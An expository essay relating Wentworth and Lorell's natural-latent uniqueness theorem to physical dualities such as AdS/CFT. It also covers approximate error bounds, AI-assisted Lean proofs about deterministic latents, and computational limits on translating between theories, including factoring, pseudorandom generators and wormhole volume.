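Wentworth and Lorell make a similar argument about scientific change. A theorist who worries that a future theory will discard today's concepts can work with natural latents over two parts of the world that the present theory predicts correctly. Any later theory that makes the same predictions and has latents that fully explain how the two parts are connected will also determine those natural latents. Their example is general relativity, which has to reproduce Newton's theory of gravity in the appropriate limit. The same guarantee covers a dual theory, and the only difference is that physicists already have it.

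### A gravity theory and its boundary

The most studied duality in string theory is AdS/CFT. It relates a theory with gravity in anti-de Sitter space ("the bulk"), which has a negative cosmological constant, to a theory without gravity on the boundary of that space, which has one dimension fewer. The boundary theory is a conformal field theory, roughly a quantum theory that looks the same at every scale. In the original example, which De Haro and colleagues describe, the bulk theory has five dimensions and the boundary theory has four. Depth in the bulk corresponds to the energy scale on the boundary.

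*Dualities and Emergent Gravity* (De Haro, 2015) summarises the dictionary in one formula, which equates two totals. The first is the gravity theory's total over everything that can happen inside, given fixed values of the bulk fields at the boundary. The second is a total in the boundary theory, where those same values act as a source, meaning an externally applied field. Physicists vary the source to obtain the boundary theory's correlations.

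We can test whether this dictionary respects parts by dividing a circular boundary into three arcs. A field at the centre of the bulk matches a quantity on any two arcs together, but no quantity on a single arc. For a field very near the boundary, losing the one nearby arc destroys all information about it. So the dictionary doesn't send a part in the middle of the bulk to one part of the boundary.

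In *Bulk Locality and Quantum Error Correction in AdS/CFT* (2014), Almheiri, Dong and Harlow compare this with a code that protects a message from loss. Their simplest example encodes a message of one qutrit, a three-level quantum system, in three qutrits. No single qutrit reveals anything about the message, but any two are enough to reconstruct it perfectly. The message stands for the bulk and the three qutrits for the boundary. According to *Holographic tensor network models and quantum error correction* (2021), needing two qutrits corresponds to needing a large region of the boundary to recover information from deep in the bulk.

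The state space of three qutrits has 27 dimensions, and the encoded messages occupy only three of them. Since AdS/CFT is supposed to match the two theories completely, the remaining states also need a bulk meaning. In *TASI Lectures on the Emergence of the Bulk in AdS/CFT* (2018), they represent a black hole that has swallowed the model's only bulk point.

### A secret in three shares

The conditions for a natural latent are easier to check in a classical version of the code. Brehm and Richter (2016), in *Classical Holographic Codes*, replace each qutrit with a number that can be 0, 1 or 2. A secret number determines which triples of shares are possible:

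| Secret | Possible shares, all equally likely |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 111, 222 |
| 1 | 012, 120, 201 |
| 2 | 021, 102, 210 |

Each share equals the previous one plus the secret, modulo 3. If the first two shares are 2 and 0, the secret is 1, because 2 + 1 = 0 modulo 3. But if you know only that the first share is 2, the triples 222, 201 and 210 are all possible, and each has a different secret.

Suppose all three secrets are equally likely. The secret does as follows on the tests:

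| Test | Result in bits |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the secret given one share | 1.585 |
| Uncertainty about the secret given two shares | 0 |
| Information one share gives about another when the secret is known | 1.585 |

The number 1.585 is log₂ 3, the entropy of a choice among three equally likely values. The secret satisfies weak redundancy, because any two shares determine it. But it fails ordinary redundancy by the largest possible amount, because one share gives no information about it. It doesn't mediate either, because once you know the secret, any share determines the other two. The secret is therefore not a natural latent over the three shares.

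No other variable is a natural latent. Any two shares are independent, so a variable you can compute from each share alone must be a constant. A constant can't explain why two shares determine the third.

Splitting the three shares into two groups doesn't solve the problem, although splitting the rolls of a biased die into two halves did. Any split leaves one share alone, and a single share contains no information about the secret. That lone share is now a natural latent, because the three numbers always add up to a multiple of 3 and so the other two shares determine it. It carries 1.585 bits. A different split makes a different share the natural latent.

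In the model, those 1.585 bits correspond to the area of a surface in the bulk. Under the Ryu–Takayanagi formula in AdS/CFT, the entanglement between a region of the boundary and the rest is proportional to the area of the smallest bulk surface that separates them. Brehm and Richter find a classical counterpart, in which the information that one share has in common with the other two plays the role of this area. They prove a similar result for large networks of bits that cover a curved space, where the mutual information between a connected piece of the boundary and the rest, with the bulk bits fixed, equals the length of the shortest cut between them. So in the three-share model, the natural latent over a divided boundary reflects the size of a surface in the bulk but not what the bulk contains. Brehm and Richter stress that they are not proposing a classical model of AdS/CFT itself.

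Quantum theory sets a stricter limit. The no-cloning theorem forbids copying an unknown quantum state, so, as Almheiri, Dong and Harlow point out, no one can recover the same quantum message from both a boundary region and the rest of the boundary. This rules out redundancy across those two parts for any code.

A single quantity can still be redundant. Almheiri, Dong and Harlow describe a code that stores a message in two qubits so that you can measure one quantity, X, on either qubit. The two readings always agree, so their shared value is a natural latent over them. But the message also has a quantity Z that doesn't commute with X, and you can't measure Z on one qubit alone. Almheiri, Dong and Harlow prove that, in general, separate regions can both contain a set of bulk quantities only if those quantities all commute.

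As with the spins, the theorists can agree if they hold the right readings fixed. Suppose the bulk contains two distant chunks of gas, with a thermometer in each. The bulk theorist attributes each reading to the gas around that thermometer. The boundary theorist matches each reading to a complicated quantity spread over the boundary, which may be very hard to calculate. If they agree on the probabilities and on which reading came from which thermometer, and both have latents that mediate between the readings, both can determine the temperature.

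### Two meanings of "isomorphism"

Physicists often call a duality an isomorphism of theories, and natural latents are unique up to isomorphism, but the word refers to different things:

| | Dual theories | Isomorphic natural latents |
|---|---|---|
| **What matches** | Every state and every quantity | One variable |
| **Dynamics** | Must match | May differ |
| **Division into parts** | Not required | Must be the same for both agents |
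| **Same objects** | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed by the shared readings |

Two theories can be dual without sharing a latent, and they can also share a latent without being dual. The description that lists ten spins matches completely the one that gives the first spin and the list of agreements, yet Alice and Bob find different latents if each divides up their own variables. Conversely, Alice might think heat is the motion of molecules while Bob thinks it is an invisible fluid. If they expect the same readings from two thermometers, and explain the correlation by a temperature that each thermometer reveals, their latents are isomorphic. But nothing in Bob's theory corresponds to the positions of Alice's molecules, so the theories aren't dual. De Haro requires each side of a duality to be consistent in its own right and to include all the relevant quantities, and a shared temperature falls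 far short of this.

The last row of the table concerns which objects the theories describe. De Haro and colleagues warn that two parts of the world can match exactly and still be separate. Two ticket machines of the same design have identical theories, but knowing whether the first printed odd numbers doesn't help you predict what the second printed. An isomorphism ensures that two theories make the same claims, but those claims may be about different objects. The warning doesn't apply to a theory of the whole universe, because there is only one universe to describe.

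The uniqueness theorem avoids this problem by starting from shared observables. Alice's X1 and X2 must be the same readings as Bob's, not just have the same probability table. This matters even for Kramers–Wannier duality at a coupling of 0.44, where the lattice is its own dual. Alice's and Bob's theories are then identical, but the dictionary still doesn't match her individual spins with his.

### Are dual theories like two gauges?

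Rickles argues that dual theories describe the same physical content and differ only as two choices of gauge do. Choosing the more convenient theory for a problem is then like fixing a gauge. Where the theories conflict, for example in the number of dimensions, he thinks the conflict concerns structure that isn't physical. A dictionary between the theories lets you reinterpret any measurement of a quantity in one as a measurement of a different quantity in the other, so you can't use the measurement to show that either interpretation is the true one.

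Rickles recognises that his argument depends on which observables there are. In some string dualities, experiments with strings can't distinguish between two spaces with very different shapes, but an experiment with a point particle could. He replies that adding point particles gives new theories, which need not be dual. In terms of natural latents, a point particle is an extra instrument, which can add an observable on which the two theorists disagree. Similarly, a detector that distinguishes up from down makes the overall sign of a row of spins a physical fact.

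Rickles also uses an example from projective geometry, where every theorem stays true if you exchange the words "point" and "line". For example, two points determine a line, and two lines determine a point. But a true statement about a particular drawing, such as "you are looking at a line", can become false when the words are exchanged. A shared instrument reading is like the drawing, because it ties part of each theory to something both theorists can identify.

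The comparison with gauge therefore works once the readings are fixed, but it can fail if each theorist divides up their own variables. Unlike a gauge transformation, a dictionary can exchange a quantity confined to one part for one that spans several, and this can change the natural latent.

Rickles counts two theories as having the same physics if their observables and global symmetries match, whether or not their gauge symmetries do. But a duality need not ignore all gauge symmetries. De Haro and colleagues show that in gauge/gravity duality, some position-dependent symmetries of the gravity theory correspond to symmetries of the boundary theory. These symmetries don't fade at the edge of the bulk, so they are among those that can change a system relative to its surroundings.

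### What the theorem says about reality

Philosophers disagree about what a duality implies about the world. Le Bihan and Read, in *Duality and Ontology*, classify the answers open to someone who thinks physics should describe what the world is really like. They begin by asking which of the dual descriptions could be true:

- **Underdetermination:** any of them could be, and no evidence will tell us which.
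- **Discrimination:** only one of them could be.
- **Nihilism:** none of them could be, perhaps because neither theory is final.

Each answer comes in two versions, depending on whether the "common core", the mathematical structure that the dual descriptions share, could also be true as a description of the world by itself. That makes six options. Le Bihan and Read add two alternatives to the common core. One is a deeper theory that contains both duals, much as modern quantum mechanics contains both Heisenberg's matrix mechanics and Schrödinger's wave mechanics. The other is pluralism, on which the dual descriptions are each true of a different part of one fragmented world.

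The uniqueness theorem does not favour the common core, even though both theories determine the natural latent, because the core is much larger than a natural latent. The core has states, quantities and dynamics of its own, whereas the natural latent contains only what two chosen sets of readings have in common. In the ten-spin chain, the core includes the position of every disagreement, while the natural latent between the two ends includes none of them.

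Even a complete common core wouldn't eliminate the original descriptions. Le Bihan and Read point out that finding one only adds another candidate, which in a sense makes the underdetermination worse. Eliminating the originals requires a further principle. Simplicity is a practical reason to prefer a theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is true. Leibniz's identity of indiscernibles, the principle that two worlds can't differ only in ways that nothing could detect, would eliminate them, but Le Bihan and Read ask why anyone should accept it. The uniqueness theorem gives no reason to, since it establishes that Alice's and Bob's models share a variable, not that everything else in those models is unreal.

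The uniqueness theorem doesn't help with discrimination either. Le Bihan and Read allow a duality to match many solutions of one theory with a single solution of the other, as when two opposite rows of spins give the same list of agreements. If the instruments compare only neighbours, someone can argue that the list describes the world and the spins don't, but this argument again depends on Leibniz's principle. A different argument for discrimination applies to AdS/CFT, where physicists have an exact formulation of the boundary theory but only an approximate one of the bulk theory. Le Bihan and Read think it reasonable not to take the bulk theory's claims about the world seriously until it is complete. The theorem has no bearing on this argument, because it treats Alice and Bob alike.

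If either dual description could account for all the evidence by itself, it is unclear why the world should contain both structures, as pluralism claims. A natural latent doesn't remove this duplication. It could be worked out from either structure alone, just as the direction of the chain can be worked out from either Alice's fifth spin or Bob's first spin.

The theorem therefore doesn't settle which of these positions is right. It concerns models and their predictions, so it applies even to a false theory, as long as the theory gives the right probabilities for the readings and its latents mediate between them. This makes it most useful to someone who expects a deeper theory to replace both duals. String theorists hope that an unfinished "M-theory" will contain all five known superstring theories. Nobody can yet say what the world would be made of if such a theory were true. But if it accounts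 for the same readings in the way the theorem requires, it will determine the same natural latents.

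## Adding up errors when the conditions hold only approximately

Few of the natural latents above were exact. The first spin of the ten-spin chain, for example, fails the redundancy condition by about 0.03 bits. The uniqueness theorem still applies to such latents because its conclusion weakens gradually as the errors in the conditions grow.

### The bound

The mediation error of a latent Λ is I(X1; X2 | Λ), the information that the parts still share once Λ is known. The redundancy error of a latent Λ′ is H(Λ′ | X1) or H(Λ′ | X2), whichever is larger. If Λ has mediation error ε_med and Λ′ has redundancy error ε_red, then Wentworth and Lorell prove that

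H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Their proof uses the diagrams described earlier. Attaching a copy of Λ′ to a part costs at most ε_red, and the proof attaches two copies. The same bound follows from the ordinary rules of entropy:

1. Split the uncertainty about Λ′ into what X1 would remove and what would remain: H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X1). The last term is at most H(Λ′ | X1), and so at most ε_red.
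2. X1 tells you at least as much about Λ′ and X2 together as about Λ′ alone. The first term is therefore at most I(Λ′, X2; X1 | Λ).
3. Split that quantity into I(X2; X1 | Λ) + I(Λ′; X1 | Λ, X2). The first piece is ε_med. The second is at most H(Λ′ | X2), and so at most ε_red.

If Alice and Bob each have a latent with all errors at most ε, each latent leaves at most 3ε bits of uncertainty about the other. When redundancy is only approximate, the observables don't fully determine how the two latents are related, but the bound holds for any way of combining the two models that preserves each latent's relationship to the observables.

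The second ticket table, which has no exact natural latent, shows that the bound can be tight. Parity has a mediation error of 0.049 bits there. Alice's latent is the left number when that number is odd, and "even" otherwise. Its redundancy error is 0 for the left ticket, which determines it, and 0.551 bits for the right ticket. Counting these two errors separately gives a bound of 0.049 + 0 + 0.551 = 0.6 bits. The uncertainty about Alice's latent given parity is exactly 0.6 bits, because 60% of the time the latent has two equally likely values.

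### Two batches of 1,000 flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely beforehand. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median, which is whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches of flips are X1 and X2.

The batches are independent once the bias is known, so the bias has no mediation error. The first batch determines its own median, and the second batch usually gives the same one. Averaged over all possible numbers of heads, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only when the bias lies in a band about 0.06 wide around one half. The uncertainty in that band is roughly 1 bit, so the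 average is about 0.06 bits.

The theorem then implies that the bias determines Carol's median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave a sharper result as an exercise. With it, the bound falls to 0.058 bits, because one of the two redundancy errors is zero. The true value, calculated directly, is about 0.041 bits, and the two medians disagree about 1.8% of the time.

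The example illustrates the theorem with two different latents, neither of which is a good natural latent. By a further calculation, the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for only 0.9 of them. If Carol instead records which of ten equal bands contains the proportion of heads, the mediation error falls to about 1.0 bit, but the redundancy error rises to 0.44. Narrower bands reduce the mediation error and increase the redundancy error.

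More flips don't remove this trade-off. If Carol quadruples the number of flips in each batch, her estimates become twice as precise and the batches share one more bit of information, but the finest digits they share are as unreliable as before. The exact bias, treated as a stochastic natural latent, misses each redundancy condition by about half a bit no matter how large the batches are.

The same problem affects the temperature of a gas. Two separate cubic millimetres of air have the same temperature to a thousandth of a degree, but they also share about 7 bits of information about the finer digits. Rounding the temperature therefore improves redundancy but worsens mediation. Making the observables coarser too fixes this. If X1 and X2 are readings from two thermometers marked in thousandths of a degree, X1 mediates exactly, and X2 leaves only about 0.006 bits of uncertainty about X1.

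### Grouping many parts into two

Carol could have treated each flip as a separate part. If one flip from the other batch lands heads, the median of a batch is heads with a probability of about 75%, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The theorem would then allow up to 1.62 bits of uncertainty about a variable with only 1 bit of entropy, so the bound would rule nothing out. With two batches as the parts, the bound is 0.12 bits.

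Weak redundancy does not rely on single flips, but the bound still grows with the number of parts, as it did for the biased die. An error of 0.01 bits for each of 1,000 parts could add up to 10 bits. Grouping the parts into two batches leaves only two redundancy errors to add.

Grouping can't increase either error. A batch determines anything that one of its members determines, and the correlation between two batches is part of the total correlation among the flips. But grouping can change which latent is natural, as in the example of the two boxes of gas. For the coin, each batch needs enough flips to estimate the bias.

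### Chains of translations

Suppose A, B and C are the latents of three agents. Their errors add up:

H(C | A) ≤ H(B | A) + H(C | B).

You can find C from A by first finding B from A and then C from B, so the uncertainty about C given A is at most the sum of the uncertainties in the two steps. In a chain of ten agents, if each agent's latent leaves up to 0.03 bits of uncertainty about the next agent's, the first latent could leave up to 0.27 bits of uncertainty about the last.

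If all ten agents share the same two parts, this estimate is higher than necessary. The theorem applies directly to the first and last agents, so the bound is still 0.03 bits. Errors build up only when the ends of the chain share no observables. For example, the second generation of a science might share one set of instruments with the first and another set with the third. The second generation's latent would then have to be natural over both sets of readings.

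### Small averages and rare failures

Conditional entropy is an average. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* notes in a footnote that a small value may not imply that some function gives the right answer with high probability. But by a standard inequality, the probability that a single best guess is wrong is at most half the conditional entropy in bits. If Bob's latent leaves 0.01 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, his best guess is wrong at most 0.5% of the time.

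Those failures can still be severe. Suppose Bob's latent determines Alice's on 999 days out of 1,000, but on the remaining day hers could have any of 1,024 equally likely values. He lacks 10 bits on that day, so the average is again 0.01 bits. If Alice's latent is a fault code from a power station, that may be the only day Bob needs it.

A high probability of success doesn't guarantee low entropy either. If the rare day left a million bits undetermined, Bob would still be right 99.9% of the time, but the average uncertainty would be 1,000 bits.

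### One mismatch in a hundred

As the two-bit example showed, a fair bit and its copy stop having an exact natural latent as soon as the copy makes any mistakes. But the approximation error shrinks toward zero as mistakes become rarer. The left bit's redundancy error is 0.08 bits when the copy is wrong 1% of the time, and only 0.00002 bits when it is wrong one time in a million.

Two simple latents are available whatever the observables are. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is the mutual information between the parts. A copy of one part has no mediation error, and its only redundancy error is the uncertainty that the other part leaves about it. Alfred and Jeremy, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), use these latents to limit how bad the best deterministic latent can be. For the fair bit and its noisy copy, their total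 errors in bits are:

| Chance of a mismatch | Copy of the left bit | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 11% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Copying the bit is better when the mismatch rate is below about 11%, and treating the parts as unrelated is better above that.

These fallbacks can be far from the best choice. A reader gave the example of two long strings that agree on their first k random bits and are independent on their last k. The first k bits are an exact natural latent, but the constant and the two copies each have a total error of k bits.

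### When Alice and Bob almost agree

In discussion with readers, Wentworth and Lorell conceded that their theorems aren't always robust when the agents agree only approximately about the observables.

A constructed example shows what can go wrong. Alice is certain that both parts will show a string of 10,000 zeros. Bob gives this a 99.9% chance, but thinks there is a 0.1% chance that both parts will show the same random 10,000-bit string. The usual measure of the gap between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes from one using a code designed for the other. If outcomes follow Alice's distribution and the code is designed for Bob's, the divergence is log₂(1/0.999), or about 0.0014 bits.

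Yet Alice's natural latent is a constant, so it provides no information about Bob's, which is the string itself and has an entropy of about 10 bits (0.1% of 10,000, plus 0.01 for whether the rare event happens). The divergence in the other direction is infinite, because Alice assigns zero probability to outcomes that Bob thinks possible.

The damage depends on how many values the latent can have. Let t be the largest difference between the probabilities that Alice and Bob assign to any event. Suppose that Alice's latent is a function of X1 with M possible values. A standard bound on how quickly conditional entropy can change implies that moving from her probabilities to Bob's raises the latent's redundancy error by at most roughly

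t · log₂ M + h(t),

where h(t) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability t. We can add this amount to the other errors and apply the theorem in Bob's model. The same holds with the agents exchanged. In the example, t is 0.001 and Bob's string has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ values, so the extra error is about 10 bits. If the string were only 10 bits long, the extra error would be about 0.02 bits. Instruments with few possible readings therefore make approximate agreement much safer.

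This matters most when the agents learn something new. On average, a much cleverer agent may still share our concepts wherever it predicts only slightly better than we do, as readers hoped. But if the random string does appear, the disagreement between Alice and Bob is no longer slight. Bob has a 10,000-bit latent, and Alice has observed something impossible under her model.

Wentworth and Lorell say that another version of the theory, based on Solomonoff induction, is robust to such disagreements. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. This version measures information by program length instead of entropy. That seems to help in the example because, if the same random string appears in both parts, a short description of the data will contain the string once and refer back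 to it, however unlikely the agent thought the event was beforehand.

### Dualities that hold only at low energy

For some dualities, the two descriptions normally agree only approximately. In 1994, Nathan Seiberg proposed that certain pairs of supersymmetric gauge theories behave identically at low energy, although they differ at high energy. The two theories in a pair can have different gauge groups. For example, a theory with three "colours" and five "flavours" of matter has a dual with two colours and some additional neutral particles. Physicists have strong evidence for this duality, but no general proof.

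The difference in gauge groups doesn't prevent a shared latent, because instruments never measure colours. Low-energy quantities at one place in the first theory also correspond to quantities at the same place in the second. For example, a composite of two matter particles in one theory matches a single neutral particle in the other. So if the parts are large regions with instruments that respond only to low energies, the dictionary maps quantities in each part to quantities in the same part, to a good approximation.

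Only the small disagreement about probabilities, t, remains. Suppose, for illustration, that t shrinks as the square of the energy. At a thousandth of the energy where the theories separate, t would be about one in a million. The extra error would then be about 0.00003 bits for a latent with 1,024 values, and about 1 bit for a latent that recorded a million bits of detail.

The observables must also exclude rare high-energy events. If one record in a thousand contained a collision energetic enough to distinguish the two theories, t could be as large as 0.001, however well the theories agreed about the others. That error would still be small enough for a latent with few values, but it might be too large for one that described the collision in detail.

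### Removing noise from stochastic latents

Many useful latents are only stochastic, such as the exact bias of Carol's coin. If the conditions hold exactly, then whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too, as shown earlier. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that the same is true when the conditions hold approximately, so that their paper's stricter definition would lose no generality. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof.

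Four months later they published their own, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. It claimed that a stochastic latent with errors of at most ε implies a deterministic one with errors of roughly 9ε at most. The argument had two stages:

1. Replace the latent with a fresh random sample that depends only on X2. The new latent satisfies one of the stochastic redundancy conditions exactly, and an earlier theorem limited how much the other errors could grow.
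2. Adjust the latent until no error can fall without another rising. At that point, any two of its values that can occur with the same value of X2 make the same predictions about X1, so they can merge. What remains is a function of X2.

Alfred and Jeremy spent about 20 hours working through the proof to try to improve the constant, and found that the first stage failed. The earlier theorem relied on a second-order approximation that is accurate when two probabilities are nearly equal. But the proof shrank both probabilities towards zero without changing their ratio, so the neglected terms never became negligible. With Lorell's help, they found cases in which the error from this step grew without limit. The uniqueness theorem doesn't use this step, so it was unaffected.

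Alfred and Jeremy still believed the conjecture. They searched numerically for cases where the best deterministic latent had a much larger total error than the best stochastic one, and the largest ratio they found was about 1.82. A reconstruction with two fair bits that differ 11% of the time shows where the ratio comes from. The best deterministic latents are the two fallbacks, each with a total error of 0.50 bits. A stochastic latent can fall between them. When the bits agree, it equals their common value 95% of the time and the opposite value otherwise. When they disagree, its value is chosen by a fair coin toss. Its mediation error is 0.07 bits and its redundancy errors are about 0.10 bits each, for a total of 0.275 bits.

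In August 2026, Lorell announced a new proof after about a month of work with large language models. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. He described the argument as too ugly to put into prose, but the proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

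A proof checker can't verify that the formal statement means what its author intended. Here there is some independent evidence that it does, because another researcher had already written a formal version of the conjecture without using AI, and a little more code turned Lorell's proof into a proof of that version.

Contributors then reported smaller constants, first 698 and later 96. An AI-written review of the 698 version confirmed that the proof checked, but noted that 698 applied to an intermediate result and that the main theorem in the files still had the constant 1,771. A reported lower bound shows that no constant below 1.948 works for every distribution. Alfred and Jeremy's numerical search had therefore narrowly missed the worst cases.

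### A stronger version and more observables

One contributor wanted a stronger theorem. The existing result bounds only the sum of the errors, so the deterministic latent may have a larger mediation error than the stochastic one if its redundancy errors are small enough to compensate. Under the stronger version, the mediation error could not increase, and the redundancy errors would be bounded in terms of the stochastic latent's errors.

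A counterexample from the AI model Claude Opus 5 shows that this stronger version is false. It uses a fair bit and a copy that is wrong 1% of the time. The stochastic latent equals the first bit with probability 1% and is otherwise blank. It removes 1% of the correlation, and its redundancy error is 1% of 0.08 bits, or 0.0008 bits. A constant latent removes none of the correlation, so the stronger version excludes it. Every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors that total at least 0.08 bits, 100 times the stochastic latent's error. If the stochastic latent reveals the bit with probability 0.1% instead, the ratio is 1,000, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

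A stochastic latent can mix two strategies in any proportion, but a deterministic one must use one or the other. The counterexample doesn't contradict the result about sums, because the stochastic latent that reveals the bit 1% of the time has a total error of 0.91 bits, while the copy's total is only 0.08. The counterexample also works only if the mediation error isn't allowed to increase at all. If it may rise by even a small fixed amount, the constant latent is allowed once the stochastic latent reveals the bit rarely enough.

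Another contributor used GPT-5.6 to produce a Lean proof for any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number. An early version covered only weak redundancy. A later one also covers ordinary redundancy and the cases in between, in which some smaller number of parts determines the latent.

### What the constants guarantee

Suppose that a stochastic natural latent has a total error of 0.01 bits. The constants then imply the following about the best deterministic latent:

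| Constant | Status | Total error in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,771 | Announced with the 2026 proof | At most 17.71 |
| 698 | Reported later | At most 6.98 |
| 96 | Reported later | At most 0.96 |
| 1.948 | Reported lower bound on the constant | No general guarantee below 0.0195 |

The withdrawn proof would have promised errors of at most about 0.09 bits if each of the stochastic latent's errors was at most 0.01.

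Such a guarantee is useful only if it beats the fallbacks, which need no theorem. If the two parts share 5 bits of information, a constant latent has a total error of 5 bits, so the guarantees of 17.71 and 6.98 bits are worthless, but 0.96 is a large improvement. If each part is a single bit, even 0.96 is useless. To guarantee a final error of 0.1 bits, the initial total error would have to be about 0.001 bits with a factor of 96, and about 0.00006 bits with a factor of 1,771.

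Removing gauge noise adds much less error than these figures would imply. In the gauge-label example, Alice's latent combines the physical state O with a label G that has eight equally likely values. If the right-hand instrument is wrong 1% of the time, the pair (O, G) has a total stochastic error of 0.08 bits, and O alone has a total deterministic error of exactly the same size. Dropping the label therefore adds no error, so the factor is 1 instead of 96.

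Removing the label G adds little error even if the symmetry is slightly broken, so that the readings carry a little information about the label. Dropping G leaves O's redundancy errors unchanged and raises the mediation error by at most I(G; X1 | O), the information that the label gives about the left reading once the physical state is known. This follows from the same rules as the bound at the start. If that information is 0.001 bits, removing the label raises the mediation error by at most 0.001 bits.

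To do this, Alice has to know which variable is the label. If her latent mixes noise and physical information in a way she can't separate, she needs the general theorem, which has a much larger constant.

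## Checking whether the translation can be computed

If H(Λ′ | Λ) = 0, some function takes Λ to Λ′, but it may be impossible to evaluate that function in a reasonable time.

In most of the earlier examples, the function is easy to evaluate. Dropping a gauge label requires no computation, and rebuilding a row of a million spins from its first spin and its list of agreements takes about a million simple steps. The function is much harder to evaluate in two constructed examples from cryptography.

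### Multiplying and factoring

A machine picks two random 1,024-bit primes, multiplies them and shows the product N, which has about 617 digits, on two displays. X1 and X2 are both N. Alice's latent is N, and Bob's is the pair of primes, smaller one first.

Both latents are natural. Either display determines both N and the primes, because a whole number has only one prime factorisation. Once you know either latent, you know what both displays show, so no correlation remains between them. The latents are therefore isomorphic, as the uniqueness theorem requires.

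Bob can find Alice's latent by multiplying, which takes a laptop a few millionths of a second, but Alice has to factor N to find his. The usually cited factoring record is RSA-250, an 829-bit number that Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored in February 2020. The work would have taken one processor core about 2,700 years. By the standard estimate of their method's running time, a 2,048-bit number would take roughly 230 billion times as much work, so a billion cores would need more than half a million years.

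Alice might still find a better method. *Horizons Protect Church-Turing* (Susskind, 2020) notes that computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that ordinary computers can't factor large numbers in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number's length). A large enough quantum computer could do this. Whether Alice can translate therefore depends on her hardware, which doesn't appear in the theorem.

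Suppose Bob asks her for the last digit of the smaller prime. N determines the answer, but she knows no better method than guessing among 1, 3, 7 and 9. If he tells her both primes, she can check them by multiplying, but they won't help her with the next N.

All the theorem's premises hold in this example. Alice can know exactly how the machine works, so she and Bob assign the same probabilities to the displays. She also uses the left display to predict the right one perfectly. Her only problem is how long the translation takes.

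Gauge freedom can cause a similar problem. Suppose X1 and X2 each list the connections in the same computer network, but number the machines in separate random orders. If the numbering is just a convention, renumbering acts like a gauge transformation, and the natural latent is the orbit, which is the network without its numbering. To check whether two lists belong to the same orbit, you have to match up the machines. Existing programs do this quickly for almost all networks, but nobody has found a method guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

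### When limited agents stop agreeing

A pseudorandom generator is a fixed procedure that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. *Computational pseudorandomness, the wormhole growth paradox, and constraints on the AdS/CFT duality* (Bouland, Fefferman and Vazirani, 2019) explains that no observer with limited computing power can distinguish the output from a truly random string. Again, such generators are widely believed to exist, but no one has proved it.

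Let X1 be a random 128-bit seed and X2 the 1,000 bits that a secure generator produces from it. There are so many more 1,000-bit strings than seeds that two seeds almost certainly never give the same output. X2 therefore determines X1, and the seed is a natural latent of 128 bits. Computing the output from the seed is quick, but recovering the seed from the output means trying up to 2¹²⁸ seeds, which would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion seeds per second.

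A limited agent who sees only X2 sees noise. But if she sees both parts and knows the generator, she can run it on the left string and find that it produces the right one. To hide the connection from her, we have to keep the seed off the displays. Let X1 be the first 1,000 bits of output and X2 the next 1,000. Each part still determines the seed, and the seed determines both parts, so an unlimited agent still finds a 128-bit natural latent. To the limited agent, the parts look like two unrelated random strings:

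| | Unlimited agent | Limited agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible pairs of strings** | 2¹²⁸ | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| **Probability of each pair** | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ |
| **Shared information** | 128 bits | 0 |
| **Natural latent** | The seed | A constant |

This failure is more fundamental than the factoring one because the agents no longer agree on P(X1, X2), so the theorem doesn't apply. The earlier results about approximate agreement don't help either, because the limited agent assigns a probability of 2⁻¹⁸⁷² to something the unlimited agent is certain of. The limited agent can't discover her mistake with any test she has time to run.

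If she were told how the machine works, she could write down the correct model, with the seed as its latent, and in that sense agree with the unlimited agent. But after reading X1 she still couldn't work out what it implies about X2, so she would keep betting as if the strings were unrelated. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob are Bayesian agents, who automatically know what their models imply, but a limited agent may not.

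### The volume of a wormhole

Among physical dualities, AdS/CFT has prompted the most discussion of how much computation it takes to use a dictionary. The discussion began with the puzzle of what in the boundary theory corresponds to the growing volume of a wormhole. In the bulk, a wormhole joining two black holes can keep growing for a time exponential in the black hole's entropy, but local quantities in the boundary theory settle down quickly. Susskind proposed that the volume corresponds to the state's circuit complexity, the smallest number of elementary operations needed to build the state from a simple starting point.

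Bouland and colleagues argue that any answer to the puzzle has a high price:

1. Start with the boundary state that corresponds to a wormhole of zero volume. Let it evolve, and disturb one qubit at random from time to time. Each disturbance, or "shock", has four possible forms (one of which does nothing), so 20 shocks allow about a trillion histories.
2. Anyone who knows the shocks can run the evolution backwards and see how long it lasted. Bouland and colleagues conjecture that for anyone else, telling the state from a random one takes time exponential in the number of shocks, even with a quantum computer.
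3. Prepare two families of such states on n qubits, one with wormhole volumes of about n² and the other with volumes of about n³. On the boundary, nobody can efficiently tell the families apart.
4. In the bulk, the difference is enormous. You could compute the volume from the geometry, or estimate it from a chain of observers who each report whether a signal reached the next one.
5. If the dictionary were easy to compute and a quantum computer could efficiently simulate the bulk, you could therefore tell the two families apart after all.

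So either the dictionary is exponentially complex or gravity violates the quantum extended Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical process.

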